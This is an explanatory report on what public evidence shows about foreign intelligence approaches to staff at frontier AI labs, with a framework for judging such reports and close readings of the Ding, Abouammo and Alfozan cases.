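# Public evidence on intelligence approaches to frontier AI staff and its reliability

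## What an intelligence approach is, and how to judge a report of one

Frontier AI labs ("labs") are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, newspapers, security services, former employees and the labs have said that foreign intelligence services try to cultivate, recruit or deceive lab staff. Such warnings are now common, but publicly proved cases are hard to find.

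In March 2024, Axios's *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* described American AI companies as "likely already prime targets" for state espionage. It argued largely by analogy, citing Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, who told Axios he suspected the next five years in AI would look like the previous five in the semiconductor industry. In Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, people familiar with OpenAI's staff training describe warnings about outsiders who offer money, listen in cafés or try to seduce employees. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

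The same report mentions three criminal cases, but in none of them, as it describes them, did a court find that an intelligence service had approached a member of an AI lab's staff. A court convicted a former Twitter employee of spying for Saudi Arabia, but Twitter was a social media company, not an AI lab. Another court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets and giving them to China, but the report doesn't mention a recruiter. Prosecutors have also charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record conversations in a conference room, though his lawyer points out that they have not charged him with acting as a foreign agent.

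Specialists face the same shortage. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that states are seeking American AI technology "through insider recruitment and deceptive remote-hiring schemes". Their examples are North Koreans who got remote IT jobs under stolen identities, and the Google conviction. The North Koreans were impostors applying for work, which is a real problem but not an intelligence approach to staff.

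### What counts as an approach

An approach is contact with a person on behalf of a state's intelligence service, to obtain secrets from them or recruit them. It can happen online or face to face, through an officer or a go-between, and it counts even if the target refuses or never notices. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, used the word in much this sense in a 2021 speech when he mentioned more than 10,000 "disguised approaches" on professional networking sites (MI5, *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021*, 2021).

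Four other things often appear in the news under the same name.

An intelligence approach is made to a person, which distinguishes it from hacking a computer. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list network intrusion and insider recruitment as separate routes open to a state. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, a 2024 report on protecting AI models by RAND, an American research institute, similarly puts extortion and bribes in a category called "human intelligence", separate from break-ins and attacks through suppliers. A fraudulent email to an employee is a borderline case, since the sender contacts a person to get into a computer.

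An employee may also steal alone. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievance and misguided ideology as motives for rogue insiders, alongside espionage for a foreign adversary. Even espionage can begin without an approach. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, recounts how the CIA officer Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered to sell information for $50,000. The Soviets then worked hard to keep him.

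Poaching is when a rival company hires people partly for what they know. OpenAI and Apple are in litigation over files that employees allegedly took to new jobs, and Elon Musk's company xAI has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI. The information may be what a spy would want, but no state need be involved. Foreign companies and universities also routinely offer jobs to AI researchers. An offer from abroad is an intelligence approach only if an intelligence service is behind it and wants secrets or a recruit, and the employer's nationality is not enough to establish that.

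### How services recruit

Burkett describes the CIA's six-step method for finding agents, the people its officers recruit. The officer first spots someone who could supply what analysts or policymakers want to know, then assesses whether that person really has access and what motivates them. Third, the officer develops a relationship and finds out whether the person would respond to a small request. The fourth step is to ask the person to become an agent. In the fifth, the officer trains the agent and meets them to set tasks and take reports. In the sixth, a colleague takes over or the contact ends.

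Other services may not follow this scheme exactly, but they have the same reason to go slowly. An officer who asks for secrets too early risks refusal and exposure, so most of the work comes before the request.

To the target, that work looks like ordinary friendliness. Burkett recommends meeting a small need early, such as help with a visa or advice on a minor problem, because people feel obliged to return a favour. The officer looks for shared interests, offers praise, and may hint at the power to hire well-paid consultants. The first non-public information the officer requests is trivial, classically an internal telephone directory. It is useful because the target will want to stay consistent after handing it over, which makes the next request easier to grant. Burkett adds that the process need not involve blackmail, and that CIA training discourages coercion because it produces angry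 agents who do the minimum.

Little in the first three steps requires the target to break a law, and a salesman or headhunter does many of the same things. The method also leaves little evidence. Burkett reprints instructions in which the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, told recruiters to leave concrete suggestions to the target at first, to sound people out "by half-suggestions" and to keep a way out in case of refusal. Someone who turned down such a recruiter might have had only a pleasant conversation to report.

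Online recruiters can be even harder to identify. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a bulletin about Chinese military intelligence. The Government of Canada's version, *Safeguarding our secrets*, describes recruiters who pose as consultancies and begin by paying for a harmless report. It adds that foreign recruiters may never reveal whom they work for. A person can therefore go through an entire approach without being able to say that it was one. AI could make the early stages much less work for recruiters. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a paper from the American think tank SCSP, describes software that could run hundreds of developing conversations at once. The paper is a proposal for how intelligence work could change, and is not evidence that any service has used such software on lab staff.

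### What lab staff know

The best-known asset is a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without paying to train it. A company can at least restrict access to the weights, because they are digital files.

Training methods are harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. These insights are in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee could reveal some of them in a brief conversation or on a screen that someone else can see. They also keep their value when taken elsewhere. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that someone who steals a chip maker's secrets still needs the resources to build the hardware, whereas AI innovations are code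 that others can reuse quickly.

Staff also know about a lab's plans, such as what it intends to train next or where it is stuck, and they know about each other. Randy Watt, whose consultancy assesses security threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that bad actors may be looking for personal secrets they can use to blackmail individuals.

The kind of secret affects what evidence exists. Copying weights means moving a very large file, which a company may have logged, but a conversation about why a training method failed leaves no such log.

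### Four questions

Reports about spies and labs tend to run several claims together. Four questions pull them apart:

1. Was there contact?
2. Was the target a member of a lab's staff?
3. Was a state behind it?
4. Was the aim to obtain secrets?

Recruitment counts under the fourth question because a service recruits people for the secrets they can supply later. A theft by an employee acting alone and a purely technical hack both fail the first question. Poaching by a rival fails the third. An ordinary job offer from abroad fails the fourth and usually the third.

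In an invented example, an engineer at a lab gets a message on a networking site from a consultancy she has never heard of. It offers her $1,500 for a short paper on the market for AI chips. She writes it from public sources and is paid. Two weeks later, the person who contacted her asks which training methods her employer has given up on. By the time she goes to the security team, the consultancy's website has disappeared.

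The messages and the payment answer the first question, and her job answers the second. The fourth has a fairly good answer, because the second request was for something her employer keeps secret. The third has no answer. A foreign service could have run the consultancy, but so could a rival lab or an investor looking for an advantage, and any of them might have written the same messages and taken down the same website. Anyone who writes that "spies targeted an AI engineer" is guessing at the third answer.

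### Kinds of source

How fully a reader can answer the four questions depends on the report's source. The order below follows how much an outsider can check. An anonymous security officer may know more than any judge, but an outsider can check less of what the officer says.

A court finding, meaning a verdict or a guilty plea, is the most reliable kind of evidence, because either the defence has had a chance to challenge the case or the defendant has admitted the offence. But a court decides only what the charge requires. Under American law, trade-secret theft need not involve a foreign government. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent, but prosecutors do not have to show that anyone from that government contacted the thief.

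An allegation in a court filing can include names and dates, and prosecutors answer to a judge for what they file, but it remains one side's account until a court tests it. If the charges do not mention a foreign link, that does not rule one out, because prosecutors may lack proof of it or may have proof that they do not want to show in public.

Technical and company records, such as server logs, emails or a recovered device, are good evidence on the first two questions but often poor evidence on the third, because the people who run an operation choose the names and accounts that appear in them. Outsiders also usually see only what the company decides to publish.

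Official warnings have the opposite strengths. A security service has informants and intercepted messages, so it may know which state is responsible, but it usually publishes a general pattern without the individual cases. McCallum's figure of 10,000 covered five years, as the South China Morning Post reported. By October 2023, he was saying that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 Britons, according to City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk*. The first figure covers foreign spies in general and the second covers only one country, so together they don't show that approaches doubled. Neither figure shows how many of the targets worked on AI, let alone at a lab. The Five Eyes agencies list clearance holders, soldiers, academics and journalists among the people at risk, but do not mention AI companies.

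Agencies have a motive to warn, if only because they want people to report strange contacts. Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026) quotes Beijing's standing reply to such claims, "pure fabrication and malicious slander". Beijing has a motive to deny them, and a government would probably say this whether or not the claim was true, so the denial is very weak evidence either way.

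A named claimant can be questioned and has a reputation to lose. The main question is whether the person saw something or is inferring it. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, is 90% certain that Chinese spies are already inside the labs, but he gave no event that anyone could check. Commercial interest matters too. Of the security specialists in the Wall Street Journal report, Watt sells threat assessments, another runs a start-up that detects insider risks, and a third has invested in that start-up. Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for a company that sells security assessments to labs. They may all be right, but each would gain if labs took the threat more seriously.

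Unnamed sources come last. The journalist may know them well and have good reason to trust them, but readers can't judge how close the sources were to the facts or what they wanted.

### The Admiralty system

Intelligence analysts address part of this problem with the Admiralty system, which NATO adopted. It gives every report a letter based on the source's history and a number based on the report itself, as pangearesearch explains in *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, recommends the same system for intelligence about hackers. The grades below come from a NATO standard of January 2003, which Valentina Dragos posted in a working group's online forum.

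| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The standard requires the analyst to rate the source and the claim independently, so a usually reliable source with a claim that nobody can assess gets a B6. An F means that the analyst has not used the source before and does not imply that the source is unreliable.

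A good newspaper can carry a weak claim. The Wall Street Journal report opens with a stranger who befriends an OpenAI employee at a playground, and it states flatly that the stranger was a spy. A paragraph later, it explains that this is a scenario from staff training. These are two claims, and they need separate grades. The claim that OpenAI tells its staff this story might deserve a B2. The claim that a spy ever did this is a B6 at best, since the report gives no name, date or other detail that anyone could check. HMRC's *The National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)*, which covers a British variant of the grading system, distinguishes what a source knows personally from what the source does not. An employee who attended the training knows only what the trainer said about the playground.

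Repeating a report does not raise its grade. Under the NATO standard, an analyst may give a 1 only when it is certain that the new information has a different origin from what is already on file. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* and a German news agency story in the Rhein-Zeitung (2026) both took their accounts of OpenAI's warnings from the Wall Street Journal, so the three outlets' reports have a single origin.

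Grades 3, 4 and 5 depend on whether a report fits the behaviour that earlier reports attribute to the adversary, which is a serious weakness for this subject. Once enough warnings have circulated, any new story about a spy and a lab employee will fit, and an analyst can mark it "possibly true" because it matches older stories that may themselves have been based on expectation. With so few confirmed cases on this subject, a 6 will often be the more accurate grade.

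## Two convictions: a Google AI engineer and a Twitter manager

Juries in San Francisco have convicted two former employees of technology companies in cases that newspapers describe as spying. In January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, guilty of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers, but in August the judge threw out the espionage counts. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, guilty of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Abouammo didn't work on AI, and his conduct dates from 2014 and 2015, years before the current warnings about labs. His case is still much better evidence of an approach than Ding's, because prosecutors had to prove that he acted for a foreign government.

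### Three offences

The two men faced three main charges between them, and a foreign state plays a different part in each.

| Offence | What the defendant must have done | What prosecutors must prove about a foreign state |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | Taken a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, knowing and intending that this would injure the owner | Nothing |
| Economic espionage | Taken a trade secret | That the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a body it controls |
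| Acting as a foreign agent without notifying the Attorney General | Acted in the United States for a foreign government or official | That the defendant agreed to work under the direction or control of that government or official |

Trade-secret disputes can be purely commercial, like xAI's lawsuit over the engineer who left for OpenAI.

Ding's lawyers asked for the economic espionage charges to be dismissed because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. The legal news service Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria refused, since the text of the law contains no such requirement. He also rejected the argument that Ding could be guilty only if he had disclosed the secrets to someone. An engineer can therefore be guilty of economic espionage without having met a foreign official or handed anything over.

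The foreign-agent offence requires someone on the foreign government's side to direct the agent's work, so a conviction is good evidence of contact, although the agent may have volunteered. The offence doesn't require a theft or even a secret. Prosecutors have not brought this charge in the OpenAI recording case.

### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, so he had permission to see much of what he later copied. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes his method. On 21 May 2022 he began copying data from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company laptop. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. Google logged file transfers, but according to prosecutors, copying the data through Notes helped him avoid immediate detection.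 He continued uploading on and off until May 2023.

Prosecutors' count of the files grew during the case, from more than 500 in the first indictment, which the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced in March 2024, to more than 1,000 a year later. By the end, they cited 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The alleged trade secrets were only part of this material, more than 2,000 pages according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

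The secrets fell into seven categories, which covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its machines built from other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Somebody with the files would have known a good deal about how to build a machine for training large models, but none of the categories covered model weights.

Google caught Ding after he uploaded a different set of files while in China on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. According to prosecutors, he didn't mention the earlier uploads. Later that month he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer and resigned. He had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

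On 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It searched his network history only after learning this, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Although Google logs file transfers, it had taken 19 months to discover the copying. It also found footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

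### Who approached whom

On 13 June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology ("Rongshu"), a young Chinese company that made software for AI training. The emails showed that the chief executive had offered to make him chief technology officer, with a monthly salary of 100,000 yuan (about $14,800), a bonus and shares. Ding spent the winter in China and took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu, but he never told Google about his involvement with the company.

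Prosecutors said a Chinese company was courting Ding when the thefts began, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Neither that account nor the indictment establishes who made first contact, but the other party was a start-up that wanted a technical chief.

Ding took the next steps on his own initiative. By the end of May 2023 he had founded a company in Shanghai, Zhisuan Technology, with himself as chief executive. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups, and signed an agreement that gave an affiliate of the programme 7 percent of Zhisuan in return for capital. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), written by a reporter who attended the trial, describes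 Ding's pitch in Beijing that November as his attempt to become a successful entrepreneur. Days later he sent colleagues a document about Google's computing platform, with the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

The Chinese state appears late in the case, when Ding sought it out. In November 2023 he circulated a presentation that cited government policies in favour of AI. In December he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai. China sponsors such programmes to attract researchers working abroad, offering salaries, laboratory space or research money in return for their knowledge. Ding wrote that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. An internal Zhisuan memo from the same month contained plans to sell services to government agencies and universities.

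Prosecutors emphasised Ding's application to the talent programme, which shows that he hoped for state support but not that the state recruited him. They did not allege in the indictment that any official had suggested the application, asked for Google's files or known that he had them.

The record shows that Rongshu made Ding a commercial offer and that Ding acted largely on his own initiative, but not that a state directed him. The trade-secret verdict didn't require an offer or direction; it was enough that he took the files to benefit someone other than Google and knew that this would harm Google. When Chhabria upheld those convictions in June 2026, he wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

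### Why the judge threw out the espionage counts

Prosecutors charged Ding only with trade-secret theft in 2024, then added seven counts of economic espionage in February 2025, one for each category of secrets. At trial, his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that Ding "never used" the files, "never transferred them" and "never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

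According to the indictment, the thefts took place between June 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that Ding wanted to work with state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. To convict him of economic espionage, a jury had to find that he had the Chinese government in mind when he stole the files. Chhabria told prosecutors at a hearing in June that this was a "real stretch" given the dates.

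Prosecutors answered that Ding could have conceived his plan to work with the state as early as May 2022, even though he acted on it later. They also argued that his theft continued into December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer and was by then plainly interested in state customers. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete in April, and that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Fondo said they could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

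The acquittal rested on more than how prosecutors argued their case. In his ruling of 20 August, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. He said the evidence from late 2023 suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". These findings bear directly on whether there was an intelligence approach, and they don't depend on when the theft ended.

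On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The maximum sentence for each trade-secret count was ten years. Chhabria also imposed a fine, reported as $2,500 in Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) and as $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

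Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). A win for the department could restore the jury's finding about what Ding intended or knew, but it wouldn't show that anyone from the Chinese government had contacted him.

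In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in trade-secret theft or benefiting from it. No court has tested that accusation, and it concerns companies rather than an intelligence service. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

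### What newspapers made of it

The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict included two descriptions of the theft that are easy to confuse. The department wrote in its summary that Ding had stolen the secrets "for the benefit of" China, which is roughly what the jury had found. An FBI official quoted later in the announcement said that he had stolen them "on behalf of China's government", which implies that he was working for the government. Prosecutors had not alleged this in the indictment and had not needed to prove it.

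Several outlets repeated the stronger version or went beyond it. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, used "on behalf of the Chinese government" as its own description. The headline of CyberInsider's *Former Google engineer convicted for leaking AI tech secrets to China* (2026) says he leaked the files. Suresh (2026), in *Ex-Google Software Engineer Sentenced For ‘Economic Espionage’ On Sharing AI Trade Secrets*, says he shared them and had already been sentenced, although the sentence came six months later. The Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's staff training also says he gave the secrets to China, although it appeared two months after the acquittal.

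No court found that Ding gave the files to anyone in the Chinese government. Prosecutors said he moved them to his cloud account and then to his computer. He advertised his experience at Google and may have told colleagues or investors what he had learned there, but that is very different from giving the files to the Chinese government.

Some reports of the acquittal make the opposite mistake. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says in its opening that prosecutors never proved Ding was working for China. They didn't have to prove that, but they did have to prove that he intended or knew that China's government would benefit, and they failed even though this was easier to prove.

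### Abouammo and the Saudi adviser

Abouammo, a dual American and Lebanese citizen, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. The trial court's ruling, reproduced in vLex's *United States v. Abouammo*, describes his Saudi contact, Bader Binasaker, as a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, who was then running the private office of his father, the crown prince. In January 2015 the father became king and made his son minister of defence. By April the son was deputy crown prince.

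Abouammo received "a lavish wristwatch" and payments of hundreds of thousands of dollars from Binasaker, according to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, whose opinion is reprinted in the US Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. US Joint Appendix* (2026). Twitter prohibited its staff from accepting gifts worth more than $100. A luxury watch serves the same purpose as the small favours in Burkett's account and works faster, but both the watch and the bank transfers left evidence. That may be part of why this case could reach a jury when a friendlier and cheaper approach would not have.

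In return, Saudi Arabia wanted information about its critics. Abouammo had access to confidential information about Twitter users, including Saudi dissidents. It could help to identify and locate people of interest to the royal family, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. The information concerned Twitter's users rather than its technology, and an employee in a commercial job could supply it. A service looking for similar information at an AI company would therefore not necessarily start with the researchers.

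The jury found Abouammo guilty on six of 11 counts, as Axios' *Former Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022) reported. The six included the foreign-agent charge, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a document in a federal investigation. The trial judge, Edward Chen, sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the Twitter manager's convictions but sent the case back for a new sentence, because the trial court had calculated the victims' losses by an outdated method, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). Raymond (2026), in *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, reports that the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for falsifying a document in June 2026. A California jury had convicted him of that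 offence, but his only dealings with FBI agents had been at his home in Seattle. The ruling concerned where prosecutors could try him for the false document, not whether he had acted for Saudi Arabia.

Prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, another Twitter employee, who left for Saudi Arabia before a court could try him. When the US Department of Justice announced Abouammo's sentence, an official called Alzabarah "even more culpable". That may be right, but no jury has heard the case against him, so the charges remain allegations. His departure also shows a limit of court evidence, since a government can prevent a trial by sheltering the defendant.

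### The four questions

Ding's case involved contact, because the chief executive of Rongshu offered him a job. Ding was also close to being lab staff in the strict sense. He worked for Google, the parent company of Google DeepMind, on the machines that train large models, though not on the models themselves. But there is no evidence that a state was behind the offer, and Chhabria found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues had government ties. Rongshu's chief executive may have wanted Google's secrets or just an experienced engineer, and the jury didn't have to decide which. The case proves that an insider at a leading AI company stole valuable secrets, but it doesn't prove an intelligence approach.

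For Abouammo, the answer to three of the questions is yes. Binasaker contacted and paid him, was acting for Saudi Arabia, and wanted confidential information. The answer is no only on whether the target was lab staff, because Abouammo worked at Twitter. The courts described Binasaker as a prince's adviser, and the convictions didn't depend on his belonging to an intelligence service, so they establish an approach by a state, but not specifically by its intelligence service.

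## The recording device at OpenAI, 2026

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on a charge of using or trying to use a hidden device to record conversations in an executive conference room. Alfozan was plainly a lab employee, unlike Ding, whose work was peripheral to a lab, and Abouammo, who worked at a social media company. Prosecutors also say he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal and Saudi officials, but they have not charged him with working for Saudi Arabia or giving it anything. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the case.

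### The device and the arrest

Alfozan, 35, studied at MIT and Berkeley and worked at Meta for five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. He joined OpenAI in July 2025.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). People meeting there often discussed unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments and business partners. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or attend those meetings.

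The room had no camera at the time, so no footage shows who installed the recorder. Cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, according to *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Times of Israel. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him going in and looking behind the television on 5 October. That day he also left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found his ID, his wallet and a second, similar recorder, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

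Investigators also relied on computer records. They say Alfozan asked an internal tool where executives met and where outside partners met. Between 24 and 30 September, someone asked a chatbot about making and hiding a recorder. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, the account was associated with Alfozan's wife, but investigators said it shared several identifiers with his own.

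The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. The criminal complaint, which the court unsealed on 13 October, contained circumstantial evidence about the recorder but no recordings. OpenAI had recovered no files from the device's memory card. Prosecutors didn't explain in the complaint what Alfozan might have wanted to do with anything he captured.

### What the charge covers

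On 27 October a federal grand jury indicted Alfozan on one count of intercepting oral communications, according to *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*, an article in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal that recounts a San Francisco Chronicle report. A grand jury hears only the prosecution's evidence and decides whether it justifies a trial. The grand jury alleged that, between about 28 September and 5 October, Alfozan deliberately used a device to intercept conversations about OpenAI's business. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

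Under this law, it doesn't matter why someone makes a secret recording or whom it is for. An employee who records out of curiosity commits the same offence as a spy. A guilty verdict would therefore not show whether a foreign state was involved.

Prosecutors in the same district brought a different charge in the Twitter case, accusing the defendants of acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. They could have brought that charge against Alfozan if they thought they could prove it. But they have said that their investigation is continuing and that more charges could follow, so the absence of that charge doesn't prove there was no Saudi involvement.

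### The Saudi contacts

Most of the public evidence about Saudi Arabia comes from an 18 October filing in which prosecutors asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail. They wanted to show that he might flee and did not need to show that he was a spy. Having a friend in Riyadh with money and influence is relevant to flight risk even if the friendship is innocent.

Prosecutors said Alfozan was in frequent contact on WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom they didn't name. Freedom Bunker's *‘Once He Leaves, The Case Is Over’* (2026), a sarcastic blog post that quotes the filing, has the fullest account of the messages, which ran from 2025 to 5 October 2026. The royal told Alfozan about a new Saudi AI programme and repeatedly asked when he would leave OpenAI. In May 2026 the royal wrote "Saudi needs you more then the U.S.!" and Alfozan replied "100", apparently meaning that he agreed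 completely. He added that he wouldn't leave until his OpenAI stock had vested, meaning that he fully owned the shares the company had promised him.

Prosecutors did not allege that the royal had told Alfozan to plant a recorder or take anything from OpenAI. They also did not explain how the two men knew each other.

Alfozan's lawyer responded in a filing of 20 November that Alfozan "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had given investigators access to his phone (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). Giving them access is modest evidence in his favour, since a person hiding a secret relationship would have reason to refuse, though he may have expected them to get a warrant if he refused.

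In an Arabic podcast about careers, he had said that he wanted to build up expertise in the United States before returning to Saudi Arabia. He said Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had given him that advice during a visit to the Bay Area in 2016. The Los Angeles Times also found him listed as a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh.

Prosecutors said Alfozan had opened an internal OpenAI folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and searched for information about a meeting between OpenAI, the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting, adds that he looked up a visit by ministry officials to OpenAI's offices on 9 September. He later asked for internal background on the meeting, including messages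 between colleagues.

During August and September he was also in touch with people from the ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. The minister came to San Francisco in September and attended a round table that Alfozan hosted.

This is the most suggestive part of the evidence, because it connects people in the Saudi government with information inside OpenAI that they might have wanted. A ministry negotiating with a company would benefit from knowing what the company's executives say among themselves. But Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, and he was hosting the minister of a government that was courting his employer or being courted by it. An employee in that position might look up the meetings out of professional interest or annoyance that nobody had invited him. The searches fit each of these explanations, and prosecutors have not publicly produced a message in which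 a Saudi official asks for the information or Alfozan supplies it.

According to the complaint, Alfozan, his wife and another family member had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors later said that his wife and infant son had left in October on business-class tickets bought by a Saudi military official (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026).

The defence replied that Alfozan had prebooked his flight and was travelling for family and immigration reasons. If he booked before 30 September, he wasn't reacting to the discovery of the recorder. His lawyers also said that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and was applying for citizenship. A citizenship applicant has a reason to come back, although a one-way ticket makes a return look less certain.

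The official's purchase is harder to interpret. If the official paid for the family's travel before the arrest, it might have been to help with a planned departure. If the payment came after the arrest, it could have been to help the jailed man's wife and baby. It also matters whether the official used private money or acted on orders.

The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered in writing to pay whatever bail the court set for Alfozan and promised not to issue him travel documents, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays a report by Fortune. The defence presented this as a guarantee that he would stay. The offer is firm evidence that the Saudi state wanted to help him once he was in custody, but weak evidence about any earlier relationship, because governments often help citizens who get into trouble abroad.

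### From detention to release

On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported. The consulate's offer had made matters worse for him, because bail works by making the defendant, or someone close to him, lose money if he runs. If a wealthy government pays, running costs him nothing. Tse worried that "once he leaves, the case is over". One example is Ali Alzabarah, the Twitter employee who left for Saudi Arabia before he could face trial.

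Under federal law, a judge deciding on bail asks whether any conditions can reasonably assure that the defendant will return to court and that other people will be safe. The judge considers the charge, the apparent strength of the evidence and the defendant's ties to the area. Normal rules of evidence don't apply, and prosecutors can summarise their findings without calling witnesses. A bail decision therefore does not determine guilt. Neither Tse's October order nor a later order to release Alfozan could establish whether he was a Saudi agent.

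In November, evidence about the recordings grew faster than evidence of a foreign state's involvement. At a hearing early in the month, Judge Vince Chhabria, who had thrown out Ding's espionage convictions in August, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail unless prosecutors disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge. In the week before the next bail hearing, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, an AFP story in The Times of Israel, reports this statement and credits the New York Times.

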